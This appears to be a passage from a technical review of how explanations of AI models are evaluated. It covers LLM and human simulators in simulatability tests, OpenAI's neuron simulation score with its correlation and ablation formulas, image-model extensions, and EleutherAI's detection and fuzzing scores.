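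A null result like this could mean that the explanations are poor or that GPT-4 can't use explanations. Mills and colleagues tested the second possibility by giving GPT-4 explanations they knew to be true, and its predictions on new scenarios improved. They also compared GPT-4 with human evaluators and found the results broadly consistent, with some disagreements. They concluded that the benchmark should complement human evaluation, not replace it.

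### Predicting answers to related questions

Chatbots explain themselves in free text, and an explanation of one answer often has implications for others. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 answered "no" to that question.

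Their test generalizes the example. The simulator receives a question, the model's answer and explanation, and a follow-up question written by a language model. It infers the model's answer to the follow-up or decides that the explanation doesn't settle it. Precision is the share of correct inferences among the follow-ups that the simulator considers settled. Generality is one minus the average similarity between pairs of those follow-ups, so an explanation that applies to a wider variety of questions scores higher.

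People disagree about what can be inferred from an explanation. When a model was asked whether a monkey would outlive a human, its explanation compared their average lifespans. Some annotators thought this was enough to predict its answer about turtles and sharks, while others objected that it contained nothing about either animal. Chen and colleagues therefore asked annotators to treat the task as logical entailment and to use their own knowledge only where the explanation left a gap. Simulators read the explanation for one question and predict the model's answers to others, so an explanation that restates the answer is less of a problem than in the settings Hase and colleagues studied.

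Chen and colleagues studied how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explained their answers on two tasks. One was StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, and the other was choosing which of two replies people preferred. On StrategyQA, with human simulators, precision ranged from 76.8 to 83.9 percent, which the researchers considered low for a choice between two answers. Explanations written before the answer were no more precise overall than those written afterwards. To check the test, the researchers forced the models to justify the answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent, so the test can detect very bad explanations.

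Precision was also almost unrelated to how plausible people found an explanation. The correlation was 0.012, compared with 0.388 between different annotators' plausibility ratings. A developer who trains a model to produce explanations that people like can't assume those explanations will also help people predict the model.

This design has no baseline in which readers predict the answers without an explanation. The explanations may therefore contribute little to a precision of 80 percent, since readers could guess many of the follow-up answers correctly from the model's answer to the original question.

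### Concepts and class names

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, restored the control group and extended the test to explanations by concepts. A concept here is a direction in a classifier's internal state. Sparse autoencoders are one way of finding such directions, and older techniques such as non-negative matrix factorization are another. The explanation names each concept, for example by the five words that activate it most, and indicates how much it matters for each class. The test has three phases:

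1. In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task and, in some conditions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
2. In the learning phase, it sees sample texts with the classifier's outputs and, in some conditions, the concepts that mattered for each text.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the outputs on new texts, with no explanations.

Control conditions leave out the explanations but are otherwise the same. The score is the simulator's accuracy in the evaluation phase.

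The classifiers sort texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews, which a language model can often do by itself. ConSim therefore also uses anonymized class names, so the simulator has to work out what each class means from the examples and explanations.

Running 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7. Accuracies are comparable only within one setting, so Poché and colleagues ranked the explanation methods in each setting and combined the rankings as votes. Non-negative matrix factorization ranked first overall. Singular value decomposition, another technique for finding concepts, scored well on several automatic measures but produced less useful concepts. Colin and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with heat maps.

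The case for replacing human readers with language models rests partly on earlier work, in which the two tended to lead to the same conclusions. Poché and colleagues also repeated part of their experiment with Gemini models as simulators and reported consistent rankings. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on one simulator, but language models could all differ from people in the same way. They described their results as an approximation that could motivate studies with people. A 2026 replication, also led by Poché, criticized the protocol.

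### How often models and people agree

Two studies directly measured whether language models and people make the same predictions from the same explanations. Chen and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two readers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Task | Two people | Person and GPT-3.5 | Person and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
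| Preferred reply | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and GPT-3.5 did much worse. Chen and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 as the simulator on the preference task, where people agreed least, and kept human simulators on StrategyQA. They took GPT-4's slightly higher kappa on the preference task as a sign that it is less noisy than human annotators. That is possible, but human agreement on the task was too weak to provide a firm standard for comparison. GPT-4 also judged its own explanations on that task, which could have inflated their precision, although its explanations were more precise than GPT-3.5's with human simulators too.

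These figures show whether two readers draw the same inference from an explanation, but not whether it improves both readers' predictions by the same amount. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026), Hong and Roth tested this on StrategyQA by adding a first round without explanations. The language models they used as simulators, which they called judges, were GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. They also recruited 28 students to predict GPT-4's answers.

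Explanations appeared to help the judges greatly. Averaged over the models under study, they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by about 30 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. The students' accuracy rose by only 2 points, from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose far more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations sometimes led students to abandon correct predictions. For example, one student reasoned that because GPT-4 had compared mail carriers to more dangerous jobs, it would judge police work dangerous.

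Much of the difference between judges and students comes from the rules of the test. The judges could decline to guess, which counted as an error, while the students had to answer. Consider GPT-4.1 predicting GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions that GPT-4 itself had written, with step-by-step explanations. Its overall accuracy rose from 66.0 to 80.9 percent. But it attempted 76.8 percent of the questions without explanations and 91.9 percent with them, and its accuracy on those it attempted barely changed, from 86.0 to 88.1 percent. Had it flipped a coin whenever it declined, the gain would have been about 7 points instead of 15. The explanations mostly made the judge willing to answer. (The same numbers bear on the missing control in the work of Chen and colleagues, since this judge was right on 86 percent of the questions it attempted before it saw any explanation.)

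Hong and Roth also found that judge and student gave the same yes/no prediction 60.1 percent of the time without explanations and 59.1 percent with them. These figures match GPT-3.5 Turbo's average over the study's seven types of follow-up question. GPT-4.1, the stronger judge, averaged only about 57 percent in both rounds. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, chance agreement would be 50 percent, and 60 percent agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.2.

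Agreement also varied with the type of question. With explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the students on 82 percent of questions that added background facts, but on only 30 percent of those that reversed an assumption of the original question.

Agreement here is lower than the kappa of 0.486 that Chen and colleagues reported for GPT-4 on the same dataset, but the tasks differ. Chen's annotators passed a qualifying exam and judged what an explanation entails, whereas Hong and Roth's students had to guess even when they thought the explanation irrelevant. Forced guesses are noisier, and without a figure for agreement among the students, it is unclear how much of the disagreement is specific to the judges. Still, a researcher who had used only the judges would have concluded that the explanations help a great deal, although the students gained almost nothing from them.

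### A model's own reasoning against marked evidence

Hong and Roth tested two formats in January, both in the model's own words. In June, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such rationales with descriptions of the evidence a model used. Three open models answered 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages, and a judge predicted the second answer in each pair from the first, with or without an explanation. An attribution method, which changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer, identified the sentence and the word that mattered most. A fixed template then turned these into an English explanation. The table shows the rise in the percentage of exactly correct predictions when the judge had an explanation.

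| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Llama, with DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 | 17.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 3.9 |
| Sentence and most important word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Sentence and word, rewritten fluently by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

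The judge in the first three columns is GPT-5-mini. Step-by-step reasoning helped it more than any description of the evidence, but a justification written after the answer helped less than quoting the most important sentence. The ranking of a model's own rationales therefore depends on whether the model writes them before or after answering. For Llama, quoting a randomly chosen sentence instead of the most important one reduced the gain from 16.9 points to 4.5.

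Some of these gains may have little to do with understanding the model. Hong and Roth describe the judge as seeing the whole original input, including the passage, but the prompt printed in their appendix contains only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. If the judge never saw the passage, an explanation that quotes it gives the judge facts that only the answering model had. One of their examples is consistent with this. The question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and without an explanation the judge predicted that the model would answer 1890. The model's reasoning noted that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and with that explanation the judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

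Missing facts would also explain why fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quotation. One quoted sentence mentioned both an invention of 1804 and a patent of 1805, and GPT-4o-mini's rewrite kept only the patent. That answered the first question, but the second could well have been about the invention. Missing facts can't explain why GPT-5-mini gained less from the quoted sentence when the template also named an important word, because it still had all the same facts. Its gain fell from 16.9 to 8.9 points for Llama, but only from 9.9 to 8.1 for Mistral. GPT-5-mini must have been reacting to the wording as well. DeepSeek-R1 gained 3.9 points with or without the named word.

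The choice of judge affected the results almost as much as the choice of explanation. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from quoting the most important sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while the gain from step-by-step reasoning remained large. Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning raised the judge's accuracy by 24.0 points in predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points in predicting those of the other two models. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions that helped predict any of the models.

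## How a neuron description gets its simulation score

The simulators in the last section predicted a model's decisions, such as its answer to a yes/no question. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 predict the activation of a single neuron at each token. GPT-4 first wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each description was then scored by how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders adopted the procedure for their features, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call it the standard pipeline.

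GPT-4 first reads texts in which a neuron fires and writes a description of the neuron. A second copy of GPT-4 reads the description and other texts, and predicts the neuron's activation at every token. A formula then compares these predictions with the neuron's true activations.

### What the explainer reads

The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, picked the 20 that activated it most. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes on the paper, report that texts with high activations led to better descriptions than random texts. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, report that the explainer saw five texts, presumably chosen from those 20.

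The explainer receives each text as a list with one token per line, followed by a tab and the neuron's activation. OpenAI's code first rescales the neuron's positive activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, so the strongest token gets a 10 whether its original activation was 3 or 300.

An explainer that sees only the texts that activate a neuron most strongly has little evidence to show when its description is too broad. According to the paper's credits, Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad.

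### How the simulator predicts activations

The simulator, also GPT-4, receives the description and the tokens of a text but not the neuron's activations on it. The prompt first explains that each neuron responds to some particular thing in a short document, that activations run from 0 to 10, and that most are 0. A few worked examples from other neurons follow. The prompt then gives the description to be scored and the new text in the same one-token-per-line layout, with "unknown" in place of every activation.

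As GPT-4 reads a text, it assigns probabilities at each position to the tokens that might come next. OpenAI's code uses these probabilities instead of having GPT-4 write an answer. The code collects the 15 most likely tokens at the position just before each "unknown". It keeps those that are whole numbers from 0 to 10, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and averages the numbers, weighted by these probabilities.

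Suppose GPT-4 gives "0" a probability of 0.6, and "4" and "9" a probability of 0.1 each, with the rest on words that aren't numbers. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125, and the predicted activation is

0.75 × 0 + 0.125 × 4 + 0.125 × 9 ≈ 1.6

GPT-4's single most likely answer was 0, but the prediction also reflects its suspicion that the neuron might fire.

This trick lets GPT-4 make predictions for a whole text in one pass. A bad guess at one token can't affect the next, because GPT-4 sees "unknown" in every slot instead of its own guesses. GPT-4 reads from left to right, so its prediction for a token depends only on the text up to that point. The activation of a GPT-2 neuron also depends only on that text, so the simulator sees all the text that could have influenced the neuron.

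The trick needs the model's probabilities for text that a user supplies, which OpenAI's public interface for its chat models later stopped returning. OpenAI's code therefore includes another simulator, which writes out every token again with a predicted activation beside it. If the model drops or adds a token while copying, the code sets every prediction for that text to 0, so a low score from this simulator can reflect a copying error instead of a poor description.

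### The correlation

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the simulated ones s:

r = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / ( √Σ(a_t − ā)² · √Σ(s_t − s̄)² )

Here t runs over the tokens, and ā and s̄ are the averages of the two lists. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true activations, about 0 if they are unrelated to them, and negative if they tend to be high where the true activations are low.

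Take an invented neuron with the description "things related to Canada", and a six-word text in which each word is one token.

| | They | left | Canada | with | maple | syrup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation a | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulated activation s | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (a − ā)(s − s̄) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 47.5 | 4.2 | −4.2 | −0.8 |

The averages are 1.67 and 2.5. The last row adds up to 55, and the two square roots are √51.3 and √87.5, so

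r = 55 / (7.16 × 9.35) ≈ 0.82

Almost all of this comes from "Canada". The simulator also predicted an activation for the Canadian reference in "maple syrup", but one token early, on "maple" instead of "syrup". If it had correctly predicted 0 for "maple", the score would have been 0.97. If it had instead correctly predicted 2 for "syrup", the score would have been only 0.86. The error on "maple" lowers the score more here because it is larger. If the simulator had missed the peak by predicting 10 for "left" instead of "Canada", the score would have been −0.37.

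OpenAI's code combines the tokens from all of a neuron's scoring texts into one list and computes a single correlation between the predicted and true activations. A separate correlation for each text would sometimes be undefined, because in a text where the neuron never fires, the true activations are all equal and the formula divides by zero. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the scores of 400 neurons this way from GPT-4's stored predictions and reproduced every published score almost exactly.

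Pearson correlation compares well with other ways of scoring the match between a description and a unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) put 18 metrics through two sanity checks, the missing labels test and the extra labels test. Most of the commonly used metrics failed at least one, but Pearson correlation was among the five that passed both.

### Calibration and why it leaves the score unchanged

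A simulated activation of 10 means roughly "as strongly as this neuron ever fires", which could be any real value. To turn the predictions into real activations, OpenAI's procedure calibrates them with a straight line, c·s + d. Oikarinen and Weng report that Bills and colleagues calculated c and d from the correlation between predicted and true activations. The standard line of this kind, which makes the squared errors as small as possible, is

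c = r · (spread of a) / (spread of s)

d = ā − c · s̄

where spread means standard deviation. In the Canada example, c is 0.63 and d is 0.10, so the simulated 10 becomes 6.4, the 5 becomes 3.2 and each 0 becomes 0.1.

The simulation score is still 0.82. Adding d shifts every prediction and their average by the same amount, so the differences s_t − s̄ don't change. Multiplying by c multiplies each difference, and therefore both the top and bottom of the formula, by c, so c cancels out. Chen proves this for any positive c. If c is negative, the score changes sign but keeps its size.

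The simulator's predictions therefore don't need to match the neuron's real scale, but their relative sizes do need to be right. Squaring the predictions in the example turns 10 and 5 into 100 and 25 and raises the score to 0.92, because the false alarm on "maple" is now a quarter of the peak instead of half. The score partly depends on how much stronger a 10 is than a 5 on the simulator's scale.

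Calibration does affect other measures, such as the share of the variance in the true activations that the predictions account for. In the example, this share rises from 36 percent to 67 percent after calibration. With a least-squares line, the calibrated share always equals r². A score of 0.8 therefore means that the description, the simulator and the fitted line together account for 64 percent of the variance, and a score of 0.15 means about 2 percent.

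### Putting the simulated activations into the model

Calibration is essential for the second score that Bills and colleagues used, because it replaces the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the simulated ones. If the description is good, GPT-2's predictions of the next token should hardly change. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula for this ablation score:

ablation score = 1 − E_x[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E_x[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

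The terms mean the following:

- m(x) is GPT-2's normal output on a text x, a probability for every possible next token at each position.
- m(x, n = s(x)) is its output when the simulated activations replace those of neuron n.
- m(x, n = μ) is its output when the neuron is stuck at its average activation μ.
- AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two such outputs, averaged over positions. It measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical.
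- E_x is the average over texts.

Suppose the simulated activations change GPT-2's output by 0.03 on average, and the constant μ changes it by 0.04. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.03/0.04 = 0.25. Perfect predictions score 1, predictions that do as well as the constant score 0, and worse ones score below 0. Calibration by least squares gives this same baseline when the correlation is 0, because the line is flat and every prediction becomes the neuron's average.

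Atkinson and Feucht call ablation the gold standard of the two methods because it checks the description by intervening in the model. Ablation also weights errors by how much they change the model's output. An error on a token where the neuron has no influence on the output doesn't affect the ablation score, but it lowers the correlation as much as any other error of the same size.

Bills and colleagues nevertheless used the correlation for most of their results, because ablation scoring takes much more computation. One run of GPT-2 on a text gives the true activations of all its neurons, which the correlation compares with the predicted ones. The ablation score needs two further runs per text for each neuron. The team found that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for the ablation score. Oikarinen and Weng later found a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores in an image classifier,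 so the correlation predicts the ablation score but makes descriptions look better than the ablation score does. Their best method averaged 0.38 on correlation and 0.07 on ablation.

Neither score tests whether the description explains what the neuron is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods, which might cause the rest of the model to capitalize the next word or might be used to count sentences. The description "fires on periods" would let a simulator predict the activations perfectly in both cases, without showing which role the neuron has. The ablation score would then be 1, because the simulated activations would be identical to the real ones.

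### Top-and-random texts

Scoring a description also requires choosing texts for the simulator. Most neurons rarely fire strongly, so a small random sample may contain no strong activation to predict. Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, pose another problem because a short description may not fit everything they do. Atkinson and Feucht explain that Bills and colleagues still wanted to know whether the method would work if somebody solved that problem. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported top-and-random scores, which use a mixture of top-activating and random texts. In the data that OpenAI released, five of each neuron's ten scoring texts are top-activating.

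Top-and-random scores are higher than scores on random texts alone, but they support a narrower claim. OpenAI says a score of at least 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behavior. Weaker activations have little effect on the score, so if a neuron fires strongly on legal terms and weakly on French words, a description that mentions only legal terms could still score well.

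The mixture is also relevant to Gao and colleagues' complaint that simulation scores mostly reward recall. The Pearson formula penalizes false alarms, as the Canada example showed, but only if the texts include places where the simulator could raise one.

### Results for GPT-2's neurons

Over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about a third of 1 percent, had a description that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10, and lower scores in deeper layers. OpenAI added that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Even the good scores may overstate the quality of the descriptions, since Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited the top 0.6 percent and judged them far from faithful.

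For comparison, the team also predicted each neuron's activations from a lookup table of its average activation on each token. This method doesn't use the surrounding text, so its prediction for "stop" is the same after "don't" as after "bus". Dan Mossing of the team used such comparisons to find neurons that depend on context, including some that respond to similes.

A low score can have several causes. The explainer may have missed what the neuron does, or the simulator may have misapplied a good description, or the neuron may not do anything that fits in a short sentence. Bills and colleagues varied the models involved, which helps to separate these causes:

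- More capable explainers wrote better descriptions, but the improvement was slow, and GPT-4 still did worse than people.
- Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to its description and then revised it after seeing how the neuron responded to them.
- Larger simulators predicted better, but had not reached human performance.
- Larger subject models, meaning the models whose neurons GPT-4 described, had much lower scores. OpenAI suggested that their later layers may be harder to explain.
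- Training the subject model with a different activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its activation, raised the scores.

The first three results show that some of the shortfall was due to GPT-4, and the last two suggest that much of it was due to the neurons.

Another experiment supports this more directly. A model could just as well store something meaningful in a direction, a weighted combination of a layer's neurons, as in a single neuron. Bills and colleagues started from random directions and improved each one by repeating two steps:

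1. GPT-4 describes the current direction and simulates its activations, as it would for a neuron.
2. With the simulated activations held fixed, an optimizer adjusts the weights of the direction to raise the correlation between its true activations and the simulated ones.

The second step works because the direction's true activations are a weighted sum of known numbers, so the optimizer can calculate how a small change in each weight would change the correlation without querying GPT-4 again.

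In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that this average is higher than the scores of about 98.5 percent of neurons. The same explainer and simulator can evidently reach high scores when given something describable, so GPT-4's weakness can't be the only reason the neurons scored low.

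But the optimizer changed each direction to fit its description, whereas a neuron's description has to fit the neuron. Doshi-Velez and Kim warned that in this situation a proxy could improve without any gain in human understanding. The result shows that layer 10 contains directions that GPT-4 can describe and predict, but not that GPT-2 uses them in its computation.

### Simulating neurons in image models

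Oikarinen and Weng extended the simulation score to models that process images. They also objected to describing a neuron only by its strongest activations. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, they treated each channel as a neuron and averaged its activations over the image. They then switched off each neuron and measured the change in the classifier's accuracy and loss on every image. The 100 images that activated a neuron most strongly, 0.2 percent of the images, accounted on average for only 1.5 percent of the neuron's total effect, so a description based on them leaves out almost everything the neuron does.

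They therefore described each neuron by several weighted concepts. One neuron fires most strongly on snow and skiing, and more weakly on dog-like animals. A description of its top images would leave out the dogs. A linear explanation in the same paper begins

2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled

and continues with further concepts. The simulator is SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each concept c, it estimates the probability P(c | x) that the concept is present in image x. The simulated activation is the weighted sum

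s(x) = w₁ P(c₁ | x) + w₂ P(c₂ | x) + …

For an image with a 0.9 probability of a snowmobile and a 0.1 probability of a ski, these first three terms give 2.50 + 0.26 + 0 = 2.76.

Oikarinen and Weng considered it important that their simulator, SigLIP, only judges whether something is in the picture, and that they adjusted its probabilities to agree with labeled images. GPT-4 instead guesses an activation directly, which isn't how people usually think about concepts. Oikarinen and Weng also argued that the explainer and simulator should be different models. If one model does both jobs, it could write descriptions in a private code or misunderstand a concept the same way twice, and the score would still be high. Bills and colleagues recognized the risk of a private code and checked whether people also preferred the high-scoring descriptions.

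SigLIP's output for an image can be reused for every new description, so scoring takes little compute. Oikarinen and Weng used all 10,000 images in their test set and gave no extra weight to the top-activating ones. The table shows average scores for the neurons in one of ResNet-50's last layers. The first three rows are earlier methods that give each neuron a single description. Network Dissection matches a neuron to concepts people have marked in images, MILAN trains a network to describe the images that activate a neuron most, and CLIP-Dissect picks a concept using a model similar to SigLIP.

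| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.0165 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.0137 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.0215 |
| Linear explanation, concepts from image labels | 0.292 | 0.0433 |
| Linear explanation, concepts from SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.0727 |

Linear explanations had an advantage, since they can contain up to ten concepts with weights fitted to the neuron's activations on other images. The earlier methods also never aimed to predict weak activations. So the comparison mainly shows that a single phrase describing a neuron's strongest activations predicts the rest poorly. The method in the last row had a further advantage, because SigLIP models both chose the concepts and simulated the activations, though they were different versions. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test with a simulator from another family of models, and the advantage remained.

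Even the best ablation score is close to 0, the score for predicting the neuron's average activation on every image. Oikarinen and Weng compare this with the finding by Bills and colleagues that most descriptions of GPT-2 neurons had ablation scores very close to 0 on random texts.

### The same descriptions with other simulators

A simulation score depends on the simulator as well as the description. GPT-4 was also an expensive simulator. EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2. In October 2026, Chen tested cheaper simulators on 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, using GPT-4's original descriptions and the same ten texts for each neuron.

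One simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed options instead of generating text. Jev rated how well each token fit the description on a ten-level scale, from "nothing to do with the description" to "the strongest possible instance". Chen used the expected level as the predicted activation. The other was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, which received OpenAI's original prompt.

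| Simulator | Average score on 400 neurons |
|---|---|
| Jev | 0.197 |
| GPT-4, from OpenAI's stored predictions | 0.160 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.125 |

Jev scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons, which is very unlikely to be chance. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama was not statistically significant. OpenAI's method of reading probabilities also had a practical weakness when used with Llama. In a trial on 100 texts, 21 contained at least one slot where none of Llama's 20 most likely tokens was a number, so Chen couldn't score those texts and had to collect the 100 most likely tokens instead.

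Jev's lead disappeared when Chen compared only how the simulators ranked the tokens, with Jev averaging 0.074 and GPT-4 averaging 0.083. Jev could also read the whole text, while GPT-4 saw only the part up to each token, but this seems to matter little. On 100 of the neurons, hiding the rest of the text lowered Jev's score only from 0.185 to 0.182. Chen also noted that Jev's training data are secret and may include OpenAI's release, which has been public since 2023.

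The most informative qualification concerns where the lead came from. A simulator can raise its score by recognizing which texts contain what the neuron responds to, or by finding the right tokens within a text. Because the score pools all the tokens, it mixes these two abilities. Chen separates them with the identity

r = r_w · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + r_b · η · η̂

In this formula, r_w is the correlation after subtracting each text's average from its activations, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' averages. η² is the share of the variance in the true activations that comes from differences between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. About 0.027 of Jev's lead of 0.037 came from the second half of the formula, so its advantage was mostly in telling the neuron's texts from the others, and it was only slightly better at finding the tokens.

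The first ability is valuable on top-and-random sets, since five of the ten texts were chosen because the neuron fires strongly in them. A rule that ignores the description and only picks out those five scored higher than both Jev and GPT-4.

Chen didn't test any of the largest current language models, so his results don't show how much a better simulator could raise the low average score for GPT-2's neurons. But the same descriptions of the same neurons, tested on the same texts, scored an average of 0.125 with one simulator and 0.197 with another. Researchers can therefore compare scores from two studies only if both used the same simulator.

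### Where the method came from

The simulation score closely resembles forward simulation, and Hase and colleagues had already replaced the human reader with a language model in 2020. OpenAI's team may have borrowed the idea from the simulatability literature.

There is little evidence for this. The paper credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons and William Saunders with the first version of simulation and scoring, but the credits don't cover what prompted either idea. In its summary of the work, OpenAI gives its motive as automating alignment research so that explanations improve as AI models do, and it doesn't mention simulatability or the experiments with people.

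Later authors trace the method to research on image models. Oikarinen and Weng liken OpenAI's explainer to MILAN, which also summarizes what a neuron's top-activating inputs have in common, and describe simulation as a new evaluation method that Bills and colleagues proposed. Chen likewise writes that automatic description of units began in vision, with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, and that Bills and colleagues introduced the combination of explaining and simulating for language-model neurons. Neither paper cites Doshi-Velez and Kim or the experiments of Hase and Bansal.

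This ancestry accounts for the explainer better than for the simulator. The vision methods searched for a description that fits the images a neuron responds to. Predicting a neuron's activations on new inputs from the description alone is much closer to what Hase and Bansal asked their students to do. Saunders may have known of such experiments or arrived at the same test independently, which is plausible because anyone checking a claim about when something happens is likely to try predicting it.

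## Which texts the score uses and what is asked about them

A simulation score needs a predicted activation for every token, which is expensive, so GPT-4 read only ten texts for each GPT-2 neuron. A simulator can read many more texts for the same money if it answers an easier question. In July 2024, EleutherAI replaced the predicted activations with a yes-or-no answer about each text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues developed the method further in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) and compared its cost with that of simulation.

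### Yes or no instead of a number

In detection, the simulator reads a description and a few texts, then decides which texts activate the unit. EleutherAI showed it five randomly mixed texts at a time. For each feature, they used 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of its activations ranked by strength, and 20 random texts on which the feature didn't fire. Paulo and colleagues used 100 texts of each kind.

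In fuzzing, every text activates the unit, and the simulator decides whether the right tokens are marked. EleutherAI marked the activating tokens in 50 texts and random non-activating tokens in 20 others.

Paulo and colleagues estimated what it would cost to score 100,000 features on 100 texts each:

| Method | Tokens read per feature | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
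| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, from the model's probabilities | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, writing out every token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Llama and Claude gave similar detection and fuzzing scores to the same descriptions, but Claude gave higher simulation scores than Llama. Paulo and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the price of detection with Llama to that of simulation with Claude. By that comparison, detection is more than 50 times cheaper.

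The saving comes with a loss of information, including where in the text the unit fires. Take the invented Canada neuron from the last section and the text "They left Canada with maple syrup", and suppose the explainer had wrongly written "food". A simulator that predicts 10 on "syrup" and 0 elsewhere gets a simulation score of 0.05 on this text, because the neuron fires mainly on "Canada". In detection, the same simulator correctly answers yes, but because of the syrup. Fuzzing should expose the mistake, since one of the markers is on "Canada", which isn't food.

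Fuzzing has the opposite weakness. Paulo and colleagues warn that a description can score well by naming the right tokens and ignoring their context. For example, all the texts in a fuzzing test of the "stop" feature activate it, so a bus stop never appears, and the description "the word 'stop'" is enough to tell every correctly marked text from every wrongly marked one. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores.

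Fuzzing also worked badly in EleutherAI's own tests. The simulator largely failed to recognize the wrongly marked texts, even though the wrong markers were on random tokens. EleutherAI suspected the task was too hard. The simulator may instead have judged each text as a whole and ignored the markers.

A yes or no also discards the strength of the activation. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little. A feature is zero on almost every token, so a predictor that gives its average strength whenever it fires, and 0 otherwise, could capture most of the variance. Whether it does depends on how much the strength varies. For a feature that fires rarely, a predictor of this kind that is always right about when the feature fires accounts for roughly

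1 / (1 + c²)

of the variance, where c is the standard deviation of the nonzero activations divided by their average. With c = 0.5 the share is 80 percent, and with c = 1 it is only 50 percent.

Detection gives weak activations more weight than the correlation does. In the earlier example, a neuron fires strongly on legal terms and weakly on French words. If the French words make up the weakest 40% of its activations, the description "legal terms" could still get a high simulation score, but in detection it would miss 40 of 100 activating texts.

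### Balanced accuracy and recall bias

EleutherAI turned the answers into a score with balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating texts accepted + share of non-activating texts rejected)

A simulator that predicts that the unit fires on every text gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5. On EleutherAI's 50 activating and 20 non-activating texts, its plain accuracy would be 71 percent, which looks like success. Plain and balanced accuracy are equal when the two groups are the same size, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues.

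Suppose a test of the "stop" feature has 10 activating texts, five with "don't stop" and five with "won't stop", and 10 non-activating ones. The broad description, "the word 'stop'", matches all 10 activating texts. If 4 of the non-activating texts contain "stop", it matches those too and scores ½ × (1 + 0.6) = 0.8. If none of them do, it scores 1.0. The narrow description, "'stop' after 'don't'", matches 5 of the activating texts and none of the non-activating ones, so it scores ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75 in both cases.

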